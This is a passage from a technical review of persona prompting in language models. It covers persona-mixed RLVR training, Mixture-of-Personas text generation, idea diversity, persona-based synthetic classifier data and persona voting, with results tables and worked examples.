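The reward ignores style, so a correct answer in a poet's voice gets the same reward as a plain one. The penalty compares the trained model with the original model in the same role, which helps preserve the poet's voice. Ordinary RLVR does not include persona prompts, so it does nothing to preserve behaviour under them.

The formula also shows why accuracy should become more even. If the original model solves a problem with probability μ under some persona, the ideal trained model solves it with probability

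e^(1/β) μ / (e^(1/β) μ + 1 − μ)

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona. Suppose the factor is 9, and the original model solves a problem 50% of the time under one persona and 25% under another. After training, those rates rise to 90% and 75%, and the stability score rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Real training only approximates this, and it doesn't help under a persona with which the model never finds the answer.

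Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems in several ways. They tested the resulting models on MATH500 with 16 personas not used in training. They tested role-playing with PersonaGym, where judge models rate how consistently a model keeps to its persona.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Mean accuracy | Stability | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
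| Plain solutions, with personas | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| In-character solutions, with personas | 24.8% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

(The reported stability scores differ slightly from the ratios of the accuracies shown, perhaps because of averaging over repeated runs.)

Adding personas to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) hardly changed mean accuracy but raised accuracy with the worst persona by 7 points. Personas alone were not enough to make the model stable, accurate and good at role-playing. Training it to imitate plain solutions made it stable but inaccurate and worse at role-playing. Imitating in-character solutions improved its role-playing but left it unstable.

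The results elsewhere are mixed. On easy programming problems, stability was 0.741 before training, 0.721 after RLVR and 0.767 after PerMix-RLVR. On medium ones, stability was higher after RLVR (0.400) than after PerMix-RLVR (0.355), but accuracy was only about 2%, which makes the stability ratio nearly meaningless. On AIME 2024, a very hard mathematics competition, mean accuracy was 5.8% after RLVR and 3.8% after PerMix-RLVR, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. All of these experiments started from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether the method helps larger ones.

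*Character-R1* (2026) applies verifiable rewards to role-playing, for example by rewarding responses that overlap with a reference text, so these rewards don't have to favour correctness over character. PerMix-RLVR aims to produce a model that developers can use in many roles without first searching for the best one. Such searches have mostly failed. Unlike PRISM, PerMix-RLVR needs no gate to decide when a role should apply.

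### What to hold fixed and what to retest

A developer comparing a role with no role should keep everything else the same, including the exact model version, question format, option order, temperature and scoring method, because differences in these settings can easily hide the role's effect. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy differed by 1.6 points on average between two settings, four times the 0.4-point gain from matching an expert role to the subject.

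The scoring method can greatly affect how stable a model appears. Hua and colleagues scored Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge in two ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A developer should at least check how many replies the scoring program cannot read, with and without the role.

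A comparison that holds everything but the role fixed shows the role's effect in one setting only. To find out whether the effect is general, the developer has to repeat the comparison in several settings. Suppose a role changes accuracy by +3, +2, −2 and −1 points in four question formats. The average gain is 0.5 points, but the useful finding is that the role helps in two formats and hurts in the other two. At temperatures above zero, the developer also has to run each prompt several times.

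A persona's effect especially needs retesting when the model changes or the prompt is reworded. Effects measured on one model carry over poorly to another. In all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested with reworded prompts, estimates made after the rewording predicted persona effects better than the old estimates did. The old estimates often lost less accuracy when only the examples in the prompt changed.

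Rewording a persona may change the size of its effect more than the direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice written under a language-based persona with advice generated in the language itself. Across three wordings of the persona, the linguistic differences varied in size, but 14 of 17 kept the same direction. The three that reversed were not significant to begin with.

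Adding details to a persona also calls for a new test. Zhou and colleagues found that, in models without instruction tuning, a trait kept only 2 to 10% of its effect inside a full profile. A developer who measures the effect of "cautious" on its own can't assume that the word will have much effect in a page-long biography.

A retest doesn't have to be large. With eight new questions per trait, Zhou and colleagues usually got better results by adjusting the old estimates than by updating them with the new data. With 64, updating worked better in all 12 of their comparisons. Retesting with 64 questions per trait took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models, but mostly because they were testing 287 persona statements at once.

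## How are personas written from example texts and mixed?

Researchers wrote most of the personas in the studies above, but a language model can also write them from real people's texts. *Persona Hub* (2024), for example, is a collection of one billion personas compiled automatically from web data. Other projects start from census statistics, social media posts or biographies invented by a model. *MetaPersona* (2026) calls these methods heuristic because researchers still lack a principled way to decide which attributes a persona should include.

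Ngoc Bui and colleagues present a method called Mixture of Personas (MoP) in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*. It aims to generate texts, such as news items or film reviews, that vary in the same way as texts from a real population. For each new text, the method draws a persona and a real sample text at random and puts both in the prompt.

### From texts to role descriptions

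MoP starts with a set of texts and needs no information about who wrote them. A sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the K-means algorithm uses these embeddings to sort the texts into K groups. K-means starts with K provisional centres. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Bui and colleagues used 100 groups in their main experiments.

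A language model then reads the texts in each group and writes a short persona that covers the writer's focus, style and interests. The prompt includes a sample answer. For AG News, a dataset of short news items about world affairs, sports, business and technology, the sample begins "You are a sports reporter, specializing in baseball news". The researchers therefore decided in advance that the personas would be reporters with a speciality. For restaurant and film reviews, the prompt has two samples, one of a professional critic and one of a casual customer or viewer.

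These personas describe kinds of text more than kinds of people. The encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, so a group probably corresponds to a topic. A reporter who covers baseball and tennis could have items in two groups, and items by 50 reporters on the same election could all fall into one. The summarising prompt still presents each group as the work of a single reporter.

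### What goes into the generation prompt

To generate a news item, the method combines four pieces of text:

1. A system prompt, which tells the model to "embody the persona in the description".
2. The description of the persona.
3. An exemplar, which is a real news item introduced with the words "You have written the following news blurb".
4. A request for a short news blurb "similar to the above blurb".

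The paper's printed templates have a blank line where the description should be. This is probably a typesetting error, since the main text and the method diagram both show the description in the prompt with the exemplar. For restaurant and IMDB film reviews, the prompt also includes the name of the restaurant or film.

### Drawing one persona at a time

Without exemplars, the probability that the method produces text y for input x is

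p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k p(y | g_k, x)

Here g_k is the description of persona k, and π_k is its mixing weight, the probability of drawing that persona. The weights sum to one.

Suppose a critic persona praises a certain film with probability 0.4 and a casual viewer persona praises it with probability 0.8. If the weights are 0.25 for the critic and 0.75 for the viewer, the probability of a favourable review is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.70. Reversing the weights lowers it to 0.50 without changing either persona. Each review still comes from one persona, so the method produces a mix of critics' and viewers' reviews rather than reviews that compromise between the two.

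The right weights may depend on the film, since an art-house film may attract more critics and an action film more casual viewers. A small gating network therefore sets the weights for each input. It converts the embeddings of the input and of each persona into vectors of 128 numbers and multiplies them to get a score s_k for each persona. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

π_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

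If the critic's score is 0 and the viewer's is 1.1, the exponentials are 1 and about 3, which gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The AG News prompt includes no title or other input, so the weights for news are presumably about the same every time.

### Drawing an exemplar as well

Bui and colleagues expected descriptions alone to produce texts that were too similar to one another, so they added a second draw. After choosing persona k, the method chooses an exemplar from a pool of 1,000 real texts. The full formula is

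p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k Σ_j Ω_kj p(y | g_k, x_j, y_j, x)

where (x_j, y_j) is exemplar j with its own input, and Ω_kj is the probability of drawing it for persona k. A second gate computes these weights from the similarity of the exemplar to both the input and the persona, again using softmax. Any exemplar can go with any persona, including one from a different group. If the sports reporter has a weight of 0.05 and a certain match report has a weight of 0.02 for that persona, the method uses the pair once in every 1,000 texts on average.

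Each persona also has its own temperature, which starts at 0.6 and changes during training.

### How the weights are learned

Training adjusts the two gates and the temperatures so that the method gives the highest possible probability to real texts. In symbols, it maximises

Σ_i log Σ_k Σ_j π_k Ω_kj p(y_i | g_k, x_j, y_j, x_i)

where y_i is a real text and x_i is its input. The language model itself does not change.

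In the film example, if 70% of the real reviews are favourable, the objective is highest when the mixture also gives 70%, which requires the weights 0.25 and 0.75. If 50% are favourable, the reversed weights are best. If 90% are favourable, no weights can match that share, because the share from a mixture of these two personas always lies between 40% and 80%. Exemplars extend this range, since a persona may behave differently with each one.

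With 100 personas and 1,000 exemplars, computing the full objective would mean running the language model 100,000 times for every training text. Bui and colleagues therefore run it only for the four pairs of persona and exemplar with the highest weights, so training may never include a good pair that starts with a low weight.

The pool of exemplars also comes from the training texts, so it can contain the text that the method has to predict. Drawing that text as the exemplar would make the prediction easiest, because a model can easily repeat a text it has just been given. The gate would then learn to select the target text. To prevent this, the method masks the target text during training. However, masking does not remove a second report of the same event, so near-duplicates in the pool could still have a similar effect.

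Training the gate requires word probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Text can be generated without them, so a gate trained on one model can choose personas and exemplars for another.

### How closely do the generated texts match real ones?

Bui and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 5,000 texts with each method. They compared these with real texts from a separate test set, using three embedding-based measures.

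Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers first used for images, compares the average and the spread of the two sets. For a single number per text, the formula would be

FID = (m_real − m_gen)² + (s_real − s_gen)²

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. If the means are equal but the standard deviations are 1 for the real texts and 0.4 for the generated ones, FID is 0.36. Generated texts that are typical but too uniform therefore get a worse score. The full version also takes into account how the numbers in an embedding vary together. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and spread.

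MAUVE clusters the real and generated texts together and compares how each set is distributed across the clusters. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that MAUVE penalises both kinds of real text that the model fails to produce and kinds of generated text that people rarely write. Let P be the share of real texts in each cluster, Q the share of generated texts, and R a blend of the two, λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, MAUVE plots exp(−c · KL(Q ‖ R)) against exp(−c · KL(P ‖ R)), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a constant that the researcher chooses. The score is the area under the curve, and a score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

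Bui and colleagues set c to 1, which makes low scores look better than they are. If no cluster contained both real and generated texts, the two quantities would be 1 − λ and λ, and the curve would be a straight line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The useful range in their experiments is therefore about 0.5 to 1, so a score of 0.55 means the generated texts have very little in common with the real ones.

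The third measure, KL Cosine, compares only the variety of the two sets. It computes the similarity of every pair of texts within each set and compares the two distributions of similarities, with 0 as the best score.

These are the results on AG News, including versions of MoP with a part removed or replaced:

| Method | FID | MAUVE | KL Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGen (plain prompt that names the topic) | 3.535 | 0.587 | 0.241 |
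| AttrPrompt (adds random attributes such as style and location) | 2.193 | 0.648 | 0.150 |
| PICLe (examples chosen to fit a persona) | 2.200 | 0.740 | 0.490 |
| ProGen (examples chosen from the model's own texts) | 1.980 | 0.767 | 0.103 |
| MoP | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.069 |
| MoP without exemplars | 3.694 | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| MoP with generic personas | 1.674 | 0.807 | 0.174 |
| MoP with random personas and the most similar exemplars | 1.814 | 0.622 | 0.061 |

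The full method's FID was less than half that of ProGen, the best alternative. The full method also had the best FID and MAUVE on the three other datasets, which cover restaurant reviews and two kinds of film review. On IMDB film reviews, its FID was 0.771, compared with 2.477 for the best alternative.

Some of this advantage comes from the data each method could use. MoP puts a real news item in every prompt, while ZeroGen and AttrPrompt include none and ProGen draws its examples from texts the model has written. The same encoder also forms the groups, feeds the gates and computes the scores, so MoP may be especially good at matching the features this encoder picks up. Scoring the texts with a different encoder would test this.

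### How much of the effect comes from the role?

On their own, the 100 personas written from real news did not bring the model's output closer to real news. Without exemplars, FID was 3.694, slightly worse than the plain prompt's 3.535, and MAUVE was close to its lower limit. The comparison with the plain prompt slightly disadvantages the personas, because the plain prompt named the topic and ran at temperature 1. MoP's temperatures started at 0.6, which would tend to make its texts more alike.

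With exemplars, the content of the personas did seem to matter. FID was 0.951 with data-derived personas and 1.674 with the generic personas in the table, which were 100 descriptions that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the dataset. Compared with data-derived personas without exemplars, generic personas with exemplars lowered FID by 2.02 points, about three-quarters of the 2.74-point reduction from data-derived personas with exemplars.

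That last quarter may come from better exemplar selection rather than from the role's effect on the model. In MoP, a persona is part of the prompt and also helps the gate choose an exemplar. Personas written from the dataset have embeddings close to those of its texts, so they may improve this choice even if the model ignores the description. One could separate the two effects by using the personas to select exemplars but leaving them out of the prompt.

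Bui and colleagues also did not test exemplars without a persona, so their results don't show whether data-derived personas help or generic ones do harm. If exemplars alone had an FID of about 0.95, the data-derived personas would add nothing and the generic ones would do harm. If the FID were about 1.7, the generic personas would make no difference and the data-derived ones would help.

The results with random personas suggest that selection matters a lot. This version used the same 100 data-derived personas but drew each with equal probability and paired it with the exemplars most similar to it. FID rose to 1.814, which is worse than the version with generic personas and a trained gate. The texts were about as varied as real news, judging by KL Cosine, but MAUVE was only 0.622. This is probably because the groups differ in size. If one group contains 40 news items and another contains two,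 drawing their personas with equal probability produces far too many texts like those in the smaller group.

A test of the prompt's wording supports the same conclusion. The usual prompt introduces the exemplar as something the persona has written. Replacing this with "Example news blurb:" hardly changed FID (from 0.951 to 0.955) and slightly raised MAUVE (from 0.871 to 0.883), so telling the model that the exemplar was its own earlier work brought no measurable benefit.

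Kang and colleagues offer a reason why a sample might do more than a description. They treat a language model as a mixture over possible writers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z stands for the hidden state of the writer, such as beliefs, mood and goals. This has the same form as the MoP formula, but the context determines the weights and there is no separate gate. A short list of traits fits a very large number of people, so it leaves z mostly open. "You are a sports reporter" says nothing about sentence length or how to credit a news agency, for instance, while a single match report shows both.

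Kang and colleagues say this description fits models before instruction tuning, which they say tends to give a model one consistent voice. Their main experiments compare models before and after instruction tuning, so they do not directly compare samples with descriptions. If instruction tuning does have this effect, it would help explain why an instruction-tuned Llama needed a real news item in the prompt before its texts looked like news.

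### Could the model be copying the exemplars?

The model would also score well if it mostly copied its exemplars. The prompt asks for something similar to a real news item, and FID and MAUVE reward similarity to other real news items from the same source, so a program that returned its exemplars word for word would probably do very well on both.

KL Cosine would not detect such a program. If the program returned each of the 1,000 exemplars five times, only about one in 1,250 pairs among the 5,000 texts would be identical, which would barely affect the distribution of similarities.

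Bui and colleagues do not report how much the generated texts overlap with their exemplars, so the extent of copying is unknown. Two measurements would help:

- The longest run of words that each generated text shares with its exemplar, which would reveal direct copying.
- The FID of the 1,000 exemplars themselves against the test set, which would show what pure copying can achieve and give readers a reference point for a score such as 0.951.

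The results with other models don't settle whether the generated texts copy their exemplars. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the texts, using the gate trained on Llama, FID fell to 0.492 and MAUVE rose to 0.957. Gemma may be better at writing varied news in the style of an exemplar, or it may stay closer to the exemplar's words. With Mistral-7B, the scores were almost the same as with Llama (FID 0.923, MAUVE 0.869). Training a good classifier on the generated texts would not rule out copying either, since text copied from real news would also be good training data.

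A close copy defeats the purpose of sharing data without revealing the originals, but close variations on real texts may still be useful if the aim is only to enlarge a training set.

### Merging several personas into one

In another experiment, Bui and colleagues drew L persona-exemplar pairs for each new text instead of a single persona. A language model merged the L personas into one, taking the sample texts into account, and the generation prompt then contained this merged persona and all L exemplars.

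| Personas merged | FID | MAUVE | KL Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 0.951 | 0.871 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.925 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.898 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 1.152 | 0.870 | 0.062 |

Merging two personas improved all three scores. Merging eight made FID clearly worse but left the other two roughly unchanged. The evidence against merging many personas therefore comes from FID alone, and the researchers do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

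Merging many personas could plausibly make the result less specific. Combining a baseball reporter with a business reporter might produce someone who covers the finances of baseball teams, a specific and realistic subject. Combining eight reporters is more likely to produce a general description that fits none of them, which would move the texts towards the middle of the distribution.

The merged description may contribute little to the gain from merging two personas, because the number of exemplars also rose from one to two. Two different news items show the model what can vary, and make it harder to answer by lightly editing one of them. Testing two exemplars with only one of the original personas would show which change helped.

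Merging also gives up the control that mixing weights provide. Suppose a critic persona praises a film with probability 0.4 and a casual viewer persona with probability 0.8. Choosing between them at random with equal weights gives praise with probability 0.6, and changing the weights changes this probability predictably. A merged "film critic with popular tastes" is a new persona whose probability of praising the film could be 0.6, 0.3 or 0.9, and can only be found by testing.

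### Do the descriptions work on other tasks?

In MoP, personas written from news help to generate more news. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas are also useful for a task unlike their source texts in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from individual people's film reviews or shopping histories and guess each person's age, sex, political party and other traits. They then used the personas to predict how demographic groups had answered five surveys.

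For each group, such as people aged 30 to 49, the researchers selected 30 personas that seemed to belong to it. For each persona, the model gave a probability for every option of each question, and the researchers averaged the 30 results. This follows the first MoP formula with every weight equal to 1/30, except that it averages the probabilities directly, with no random draw.

The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the real group. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, it was 0.169 with no information about the respondent and 0.151 when the prompt gave one trait, such as "You are Male". It was 0.163 with personas from shopping histories and 0.169 with personas from film reviews, the same as with no information. Across the five surveys, these personas had a lower error than the single trait in only three of ten comparisons,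 and by at most 0.014.

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the problem to personas that were assigned to the wrong demographic group. It is hard to tell from someone's film reviews how often that person goes to church. When the researchers assigned personas to groups accurately, the predictions improved substantially. With personas written from answers to the same survey, predictions for unseen questions also improved as the model was given more answers.

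This fits the earlier finding that traits help when they correlate with the answer. A data-derived persona can only provide information that is in its source, and even a detailed description may contain little that is relevant to the question.

### Do mixed personalities produce more varied ideas?

Sometimes the goal of mixing personas is variety. If thousands of people ask the same model for a slogan, many may get nearly the same one. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested whether a mixture of personalities reduces this problem. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for very short stories, unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe, and slogans for a new smartphone. They compared the results with 87 stories, 3,047 uses and 659 slogans that people had written without AI.

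The personas came from the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. Each of the five dimensions was set to high or low, giving 32 profiles. The model wrote an equal number of responses under each profile, without exemplars or a gate. It was instructed to let the personality influence its creative choices and style.

Azad and Baten measured variety relative to people. They computed the average similarity of pairs of responses on a scale from 0 to 1, separately for the model and for people, and then took the ratio

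ρ = (1 − model similarity) / (1 − human similarity)

A ratio of 1 means that the model's responses are as varied as people's. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4's slogans had an average similarity of about 0.93, compared with 0.60 for people's, so ρ was only about 0.18. The table shows ρ with the ordinary prompt and then with the personality mixture, both at temperature 1:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
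|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
| Unusual uses | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Slogans | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.66 → 0.93 |

Variety rose in eight of the nine cases and did not change significantly in the ninth, GPT-5.4 on unusual uses. All the estimates were below the human level, although the gap for Claude's slogans could be due to chance. In seven of the nine cases, the personalities added more variety than raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting tested.

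The increase in variety may come from the number of different prompts rather than from personality, because the mixture used 32 prompts while the ordinary condition repeated one. If 32 paraphrases of the ordinary prompt increased variety as much, developers could get the same benefit without assigning a personality.

Responses can also repeat a lot even when the ratio is high. If each of the 32 personas always returned one slogan of its own, and these slogans differed from one another as much as people's do, ρ would be 31/32, or 0.97, because two random responses would come from the same persona only once in 32 times. Yet a thousand users would share 32 slogans. At large scale, the variety within each persona matters too, and a single average over all pairs is a poor measure of it.

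The ratio measures variety, not quality or resemblance to human ideas. A model could score 1 with strange slogans if they varied enough. Embeddings also reflect phrasing, so a cheerful and a gloomy description of the same use for a shoe may count as partly different ideas. Azad and Baten grouped the unusual uses by underlying idea, but they report the gain from personalities only for the general similarity measure. Grouping the persona responses in the same way would show how many contain a new idea and how many only change the tone.

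## How is persona mixing used to steer classification?

Personas can influence a text classifier in two ways. Researchers can have a language model write training texts under many personas and then train a small classifier on those texts, or they can have a model label the same text under several personas and combine the answers. The first method uses personas only to generate the training data, so the finished classifier runs without them. The second takes several model calls for every text, but developers can change the mix of personas without retraining anything.

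### Training texts that inherit a label from their persona

A classifier needs labelled examples, and the news items that MoP generates have no labels. In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, Bui and colleagues solve this by labelling the personas. A language model assigns each of the 100 reporter personas to one of the four topics in AG News (world, sports, business or technology). Each generated item gets its persona's topic as its label, so anything by the baseball reporter is labelled sports. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 of these items and tested it on real news.

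This would not work for reviews, because the same critic can like one film and dislike another. For the three review datasets, the prompt therefore specified an opinion, as in "You watched the movie {title} and had positive impression". The model wrote 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative reviews.

In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, Inoshita and Harada (2025) also put the label in the prompt, combining detailed personas with a requested emotion to generate 500 texts for each of seven emotions. When they plotted the texts by meaning, those for joy and pleasure partly overlapped, so a text can fit another label as well as the requested one.

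These are the F1 scores that Bui and colleagues report for DistilBERT on real test texts. Each column is a source of training texts, and the last one is real texts with human labels:

| Dataset | MoP | AttrPrompt | PICLe | ProGen | ZeroGen | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.759 | 0.722 | 0.624 | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.738 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.896 |
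| SST-2 | 0.845 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.785 | 0.766 | 0.919 |
| IMDB | 0.865 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.877 |

MoP had the best score among the synthetic sources on all four datasets. Its relative gains over the best alternative on each dataset were 4.19%, 0.35%, 0.84% and 5.36%, with a mean of 2.68%. The paper describes this mean as an improvement of "up to 2.68%" over AttrPrompt, but the largest gain was 5.36%, over ZeroGen.

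The benefit varies widely between datasets. MoP closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the best alternative and real data on IMDB, about half on AG News, and less than a tenth on Yelp and SST-2. The gain on SST-2 is roughly 13 of 1,821 test sentences, and the paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs. Bui and colleagues suggest that Llama's ordinary restaurant reviews already resemble those on Yelp, which would leave little room for improvement there.

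Texts that look more like real ones do not always make better training data. Among the alternatives on AG News, ProGen's texts were closest to real news by both FID and MAUVE, but the classifier trained on them scored 0.722. AttrPrompt's texts were less realistic by those measures, and the classifier trained on them scored 0.836. On Yelp, PICLe's texts had the best FID of the alternatives but produced the worst classifier. A classifier also needs correct labels and clear differences between the classes, which neither FID nor MAUVE measures.

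### How mixing weights set the class balance

When texts inherit labels from personas, the mixing weights determine how many training texts each class gets:

share of class c = the sum of π_k over all personas k with label c

If five sports reporters each have a weight of 0.08, about 40% of the training texts will have the label "sports".

The class proportions in the training data affect how the classifier handles uncertain cases. Suppose 25% of real news items are about sports, but 40% of the training items are. The odds of sports are then 1/3 in reality and 2/3 in the training data. If the texts within each class are realistic, the classifier will double the odds of sports for every item. An item with a true probability of 40% has odds of 2/3, which the classifier doubles to 4/3, a probability of 57%. It therefore labels the item "sports" even though the item is probably not about sports.

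A developer could set the persona weights to catch more items of a rare class, for example, though this would also cause more false alarms. MoP does not offer this control directly, because its gate learns the weights without labels. The gate is trained to find weights that make real texts probable, so the class balance will be right only if those weights also reproduce the real mix of topics. For reviews, the prompts fix the balance at half positive and half negative, and the weights affect only which kinds of reviewer appear in each half.

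### Where the inherited labels go wrong

MoP can pair any persona with any exemplar, and it prompts the model to write a news item similar to the exemplar. If the sports reporter persona is paired with an item about a bank merger, the model may write about another merger, and that text will be labelled "sports". Suppose 10% of the pairs combine different topics and the model follows the exemplar's topic in 80% of those cases. Then 8% of the labels are wrong, or 400 out of 5,000. The gate uses the similarity between persona and exemplar, which should make such pairs less common, but Bui and colleagues don't report the share of correct labels.

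Mistakes in sorting the personas may do more harm, because they affect many similar texts at once. In the sorting prompt's one solved example, a reporter who covers the PC industry, Linux and companies such as Microsoft and IBM is assigned to technology. Some of this reporter's items will probably be about profits and takeovers, which could belong under business. If the persona has a weight of 0.05, all 250 of its texts get the label "technology", and the classifier learns to treat company results as technology news. A consistent error like this does not cancel out during training, as scattered errors partly would.

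A similar problem arises with reviews because the method ignores the exemplars' labels. The prompt can contain a scathing review followed by an instruction to write a positive one that is "similar to the above review".

### Labelling the texts instead of the personas

One way to avoid wrong inherited labels is to judge each text after the model has written it. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this to build training data for hate speech detection. It used 2,285 personas, 1,285 from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and 1,000 from Persona Hub. Eight language models wrote short monologues in which each persona expressed a positive or negative view of one of 34 identity groups. Four language models and two moderation tools then judged every text, which counted as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful.

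Only 21.3% of the texts from the 4chan personas and 6.8% of those from Persona Hub were hateful. (The paper attributes these figures to GPT-4o-mini alone, but that model's overall rate was 3.6%, lower than both, so they probably cover all eight models.) If every text from a 4chan persona had been labelled "hateful", nearly four in five of those labels would have been wrong. This is partly because half of the prompts asked for positive views, but even among the texts from negative prompts, at most about 43% were hateful.

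Labels inherited from a persona are much riskier for hatefulness than for news topics. A baseball reporter nearly always writes about baseball, but a language model playing a hateful person often writes something that most judges consider acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' labels to balance the classes. Only 13.9% of the 791,283 texts were hateful, so they drew equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each identity group, 67,452 in total. To check the labels, three people judged 400 of the texts, and their majority agreed with the six judges on 87% of them.

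DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier with 184 million parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.775 on four hate speech benchmarks after training on these texts. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which other researchers had trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets, scored 0.785, and further training on the persona texts raised this to 0.790. Training on the same texts raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.707 to 0.784. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six judges, scored 0.797 when it classified the benchmark texts itself. DeBERTa-v3 had learned largely from such judges, so its main advantages over them are speed and cost.

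These results show that the data are useful, but not how much the personas contributed, because the main comparisons vary the number of identity groups and the number of models writing the texts. With 10,000 texts about five groups, using eight models instead of one raised average F1 by 3.9 points. Zhang and colleagues found that persona prompts produced more varied texts than direct requests, with a mean distance between texts of 0.58 compared with 0.42. To test whether that variety helps a classifier, they would have to train one classifier on each set of texts and compare the results.

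### Three missing comparisons for MoP

Bui and colleagues also do not show that personas improved their classifiers. When they removed or replaced parts of MoP, they reported only how closely the generated texts resembled real news. Comparing their classifiers with one trained on texts generated from exemplars alone would show what the persona descriptions add. On AG News, where each text inherits its label from a persona, the texts generated without personas would need another source of labels.

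Merging two personas made the generated news more realistic, but it could make the labels worse. For example, a reporter who covers the finances of baseball teams belongs under both sports and business, but the sorting step allows only one topic.

The simplest and most important missing comparison is a DistilBERT classifier trained on the 1,000 real news items that MoP already has as exemplars, with topic labels from a language model. A model that can sort 100 personas by topic can sort 1,000 news items too. Labelling them takes 1,000 short answers instead of 5,000 generated texts, and it avoids mismatched exemplars and personas that cover several topics. The model could also label about 95,000 more items in the AG News training set. If this classifier scored 0.871 or higher, generating new texts would have brought no benefit in accuracy, though it could still help where the original texts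 are private.

### What voting can add

The other approach uses personas when the classifier is running. Suppose three personas each label 70% of texts correctly. Drawing one of them at random for each text gives an accuracy of 70%. A majority vote can do better, because it is right whenever at least two of the three are right. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

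If the three personas always give the same answer, the vote's accuracy stays at 70%, so the gain from voting depends on how often they make different mistakes.

The gain from voting also depends on how the mistakes are spread over the texts. If each voter is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the texts and 10% of the time on the rest, where the wording is misleading, average accuracy is again 70%. Three voters who err independently on each text reach only 73.6%, because voting lowers accuracy on the misleading texts. Adding more voters brings accuracy closer to 75% but not above it. Repeating one prompt with some randomness, without personas, would produce the same gain if the answers varied in the same way.

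### Thirty-one personas compare stories

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tested persona voting on a task where readers often disagree. Given a story, the model chooses which of two others is more similar to it. There were 200 items for development and 400 for testing. The researchers wrote personas for 18 practitioners with a way of analysing texts, such as a postcolonial critic or a data scientist, and 13 lay people, such as a taxi driver or a pirate. Three open models each answered as all 31 personas, which gave 93 votes per item.

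On the development items, single answers were right about 66% of the time, and the vote of all 93 answers was right 75.8% of the time. No persona averaged above 67.7% across the three models. However, the errors were far from independent. Qwen3-14B's 31 personas had an average accuracy of 69.1%. If their errors had been independent, their vote would have been right about 99% of the time, but it was right 74.3% of the time.

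The team also searched for a smaller group that would outperform the full set. The best one had eight members, five personas on Qwen and three on Gemma 3 27B, and scored 82.0% in cross-validation on the development items. On the 400 test items it scored 70.5%, one item more than the full vote's 70.25%.

The full vote also fell by 5.6 points between the two sets, so the test items were probably harder. That accounts for about half of the selected group's 11.5-point drop. The rest is unsurprising after a search through many thousands of combinations on only 200 items. On that many items, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 75% up or down by about 3 points, and a search will favour groups that scored well by luck. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight had the same weakness.

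Upravitelev and colleagues argue that diverse perspectives improved the vote. Individually, practitioner personas were slightly less accurate than lay personas (71.0% against 71.7%, after combining the three models' answers for each persona). But their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46), and their vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% against 75.3%). In theory, less correlated errors should make a vote more accurate, but the advantage here is one or two of the 200 items, and on Gemma the lay personas' vote was more accurate.

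Voting also discards minority readings, some of which may be reasonable. The feminist literary critic persona had the lowest accuracy, 63.6%. Upravitelev and colleagues note that this persona may focus on features that don't matter for the task, or may produce valid readings that the reference answers leave out. Accuracy against a single reference answer doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

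### Combining prompts to predict each group's labels

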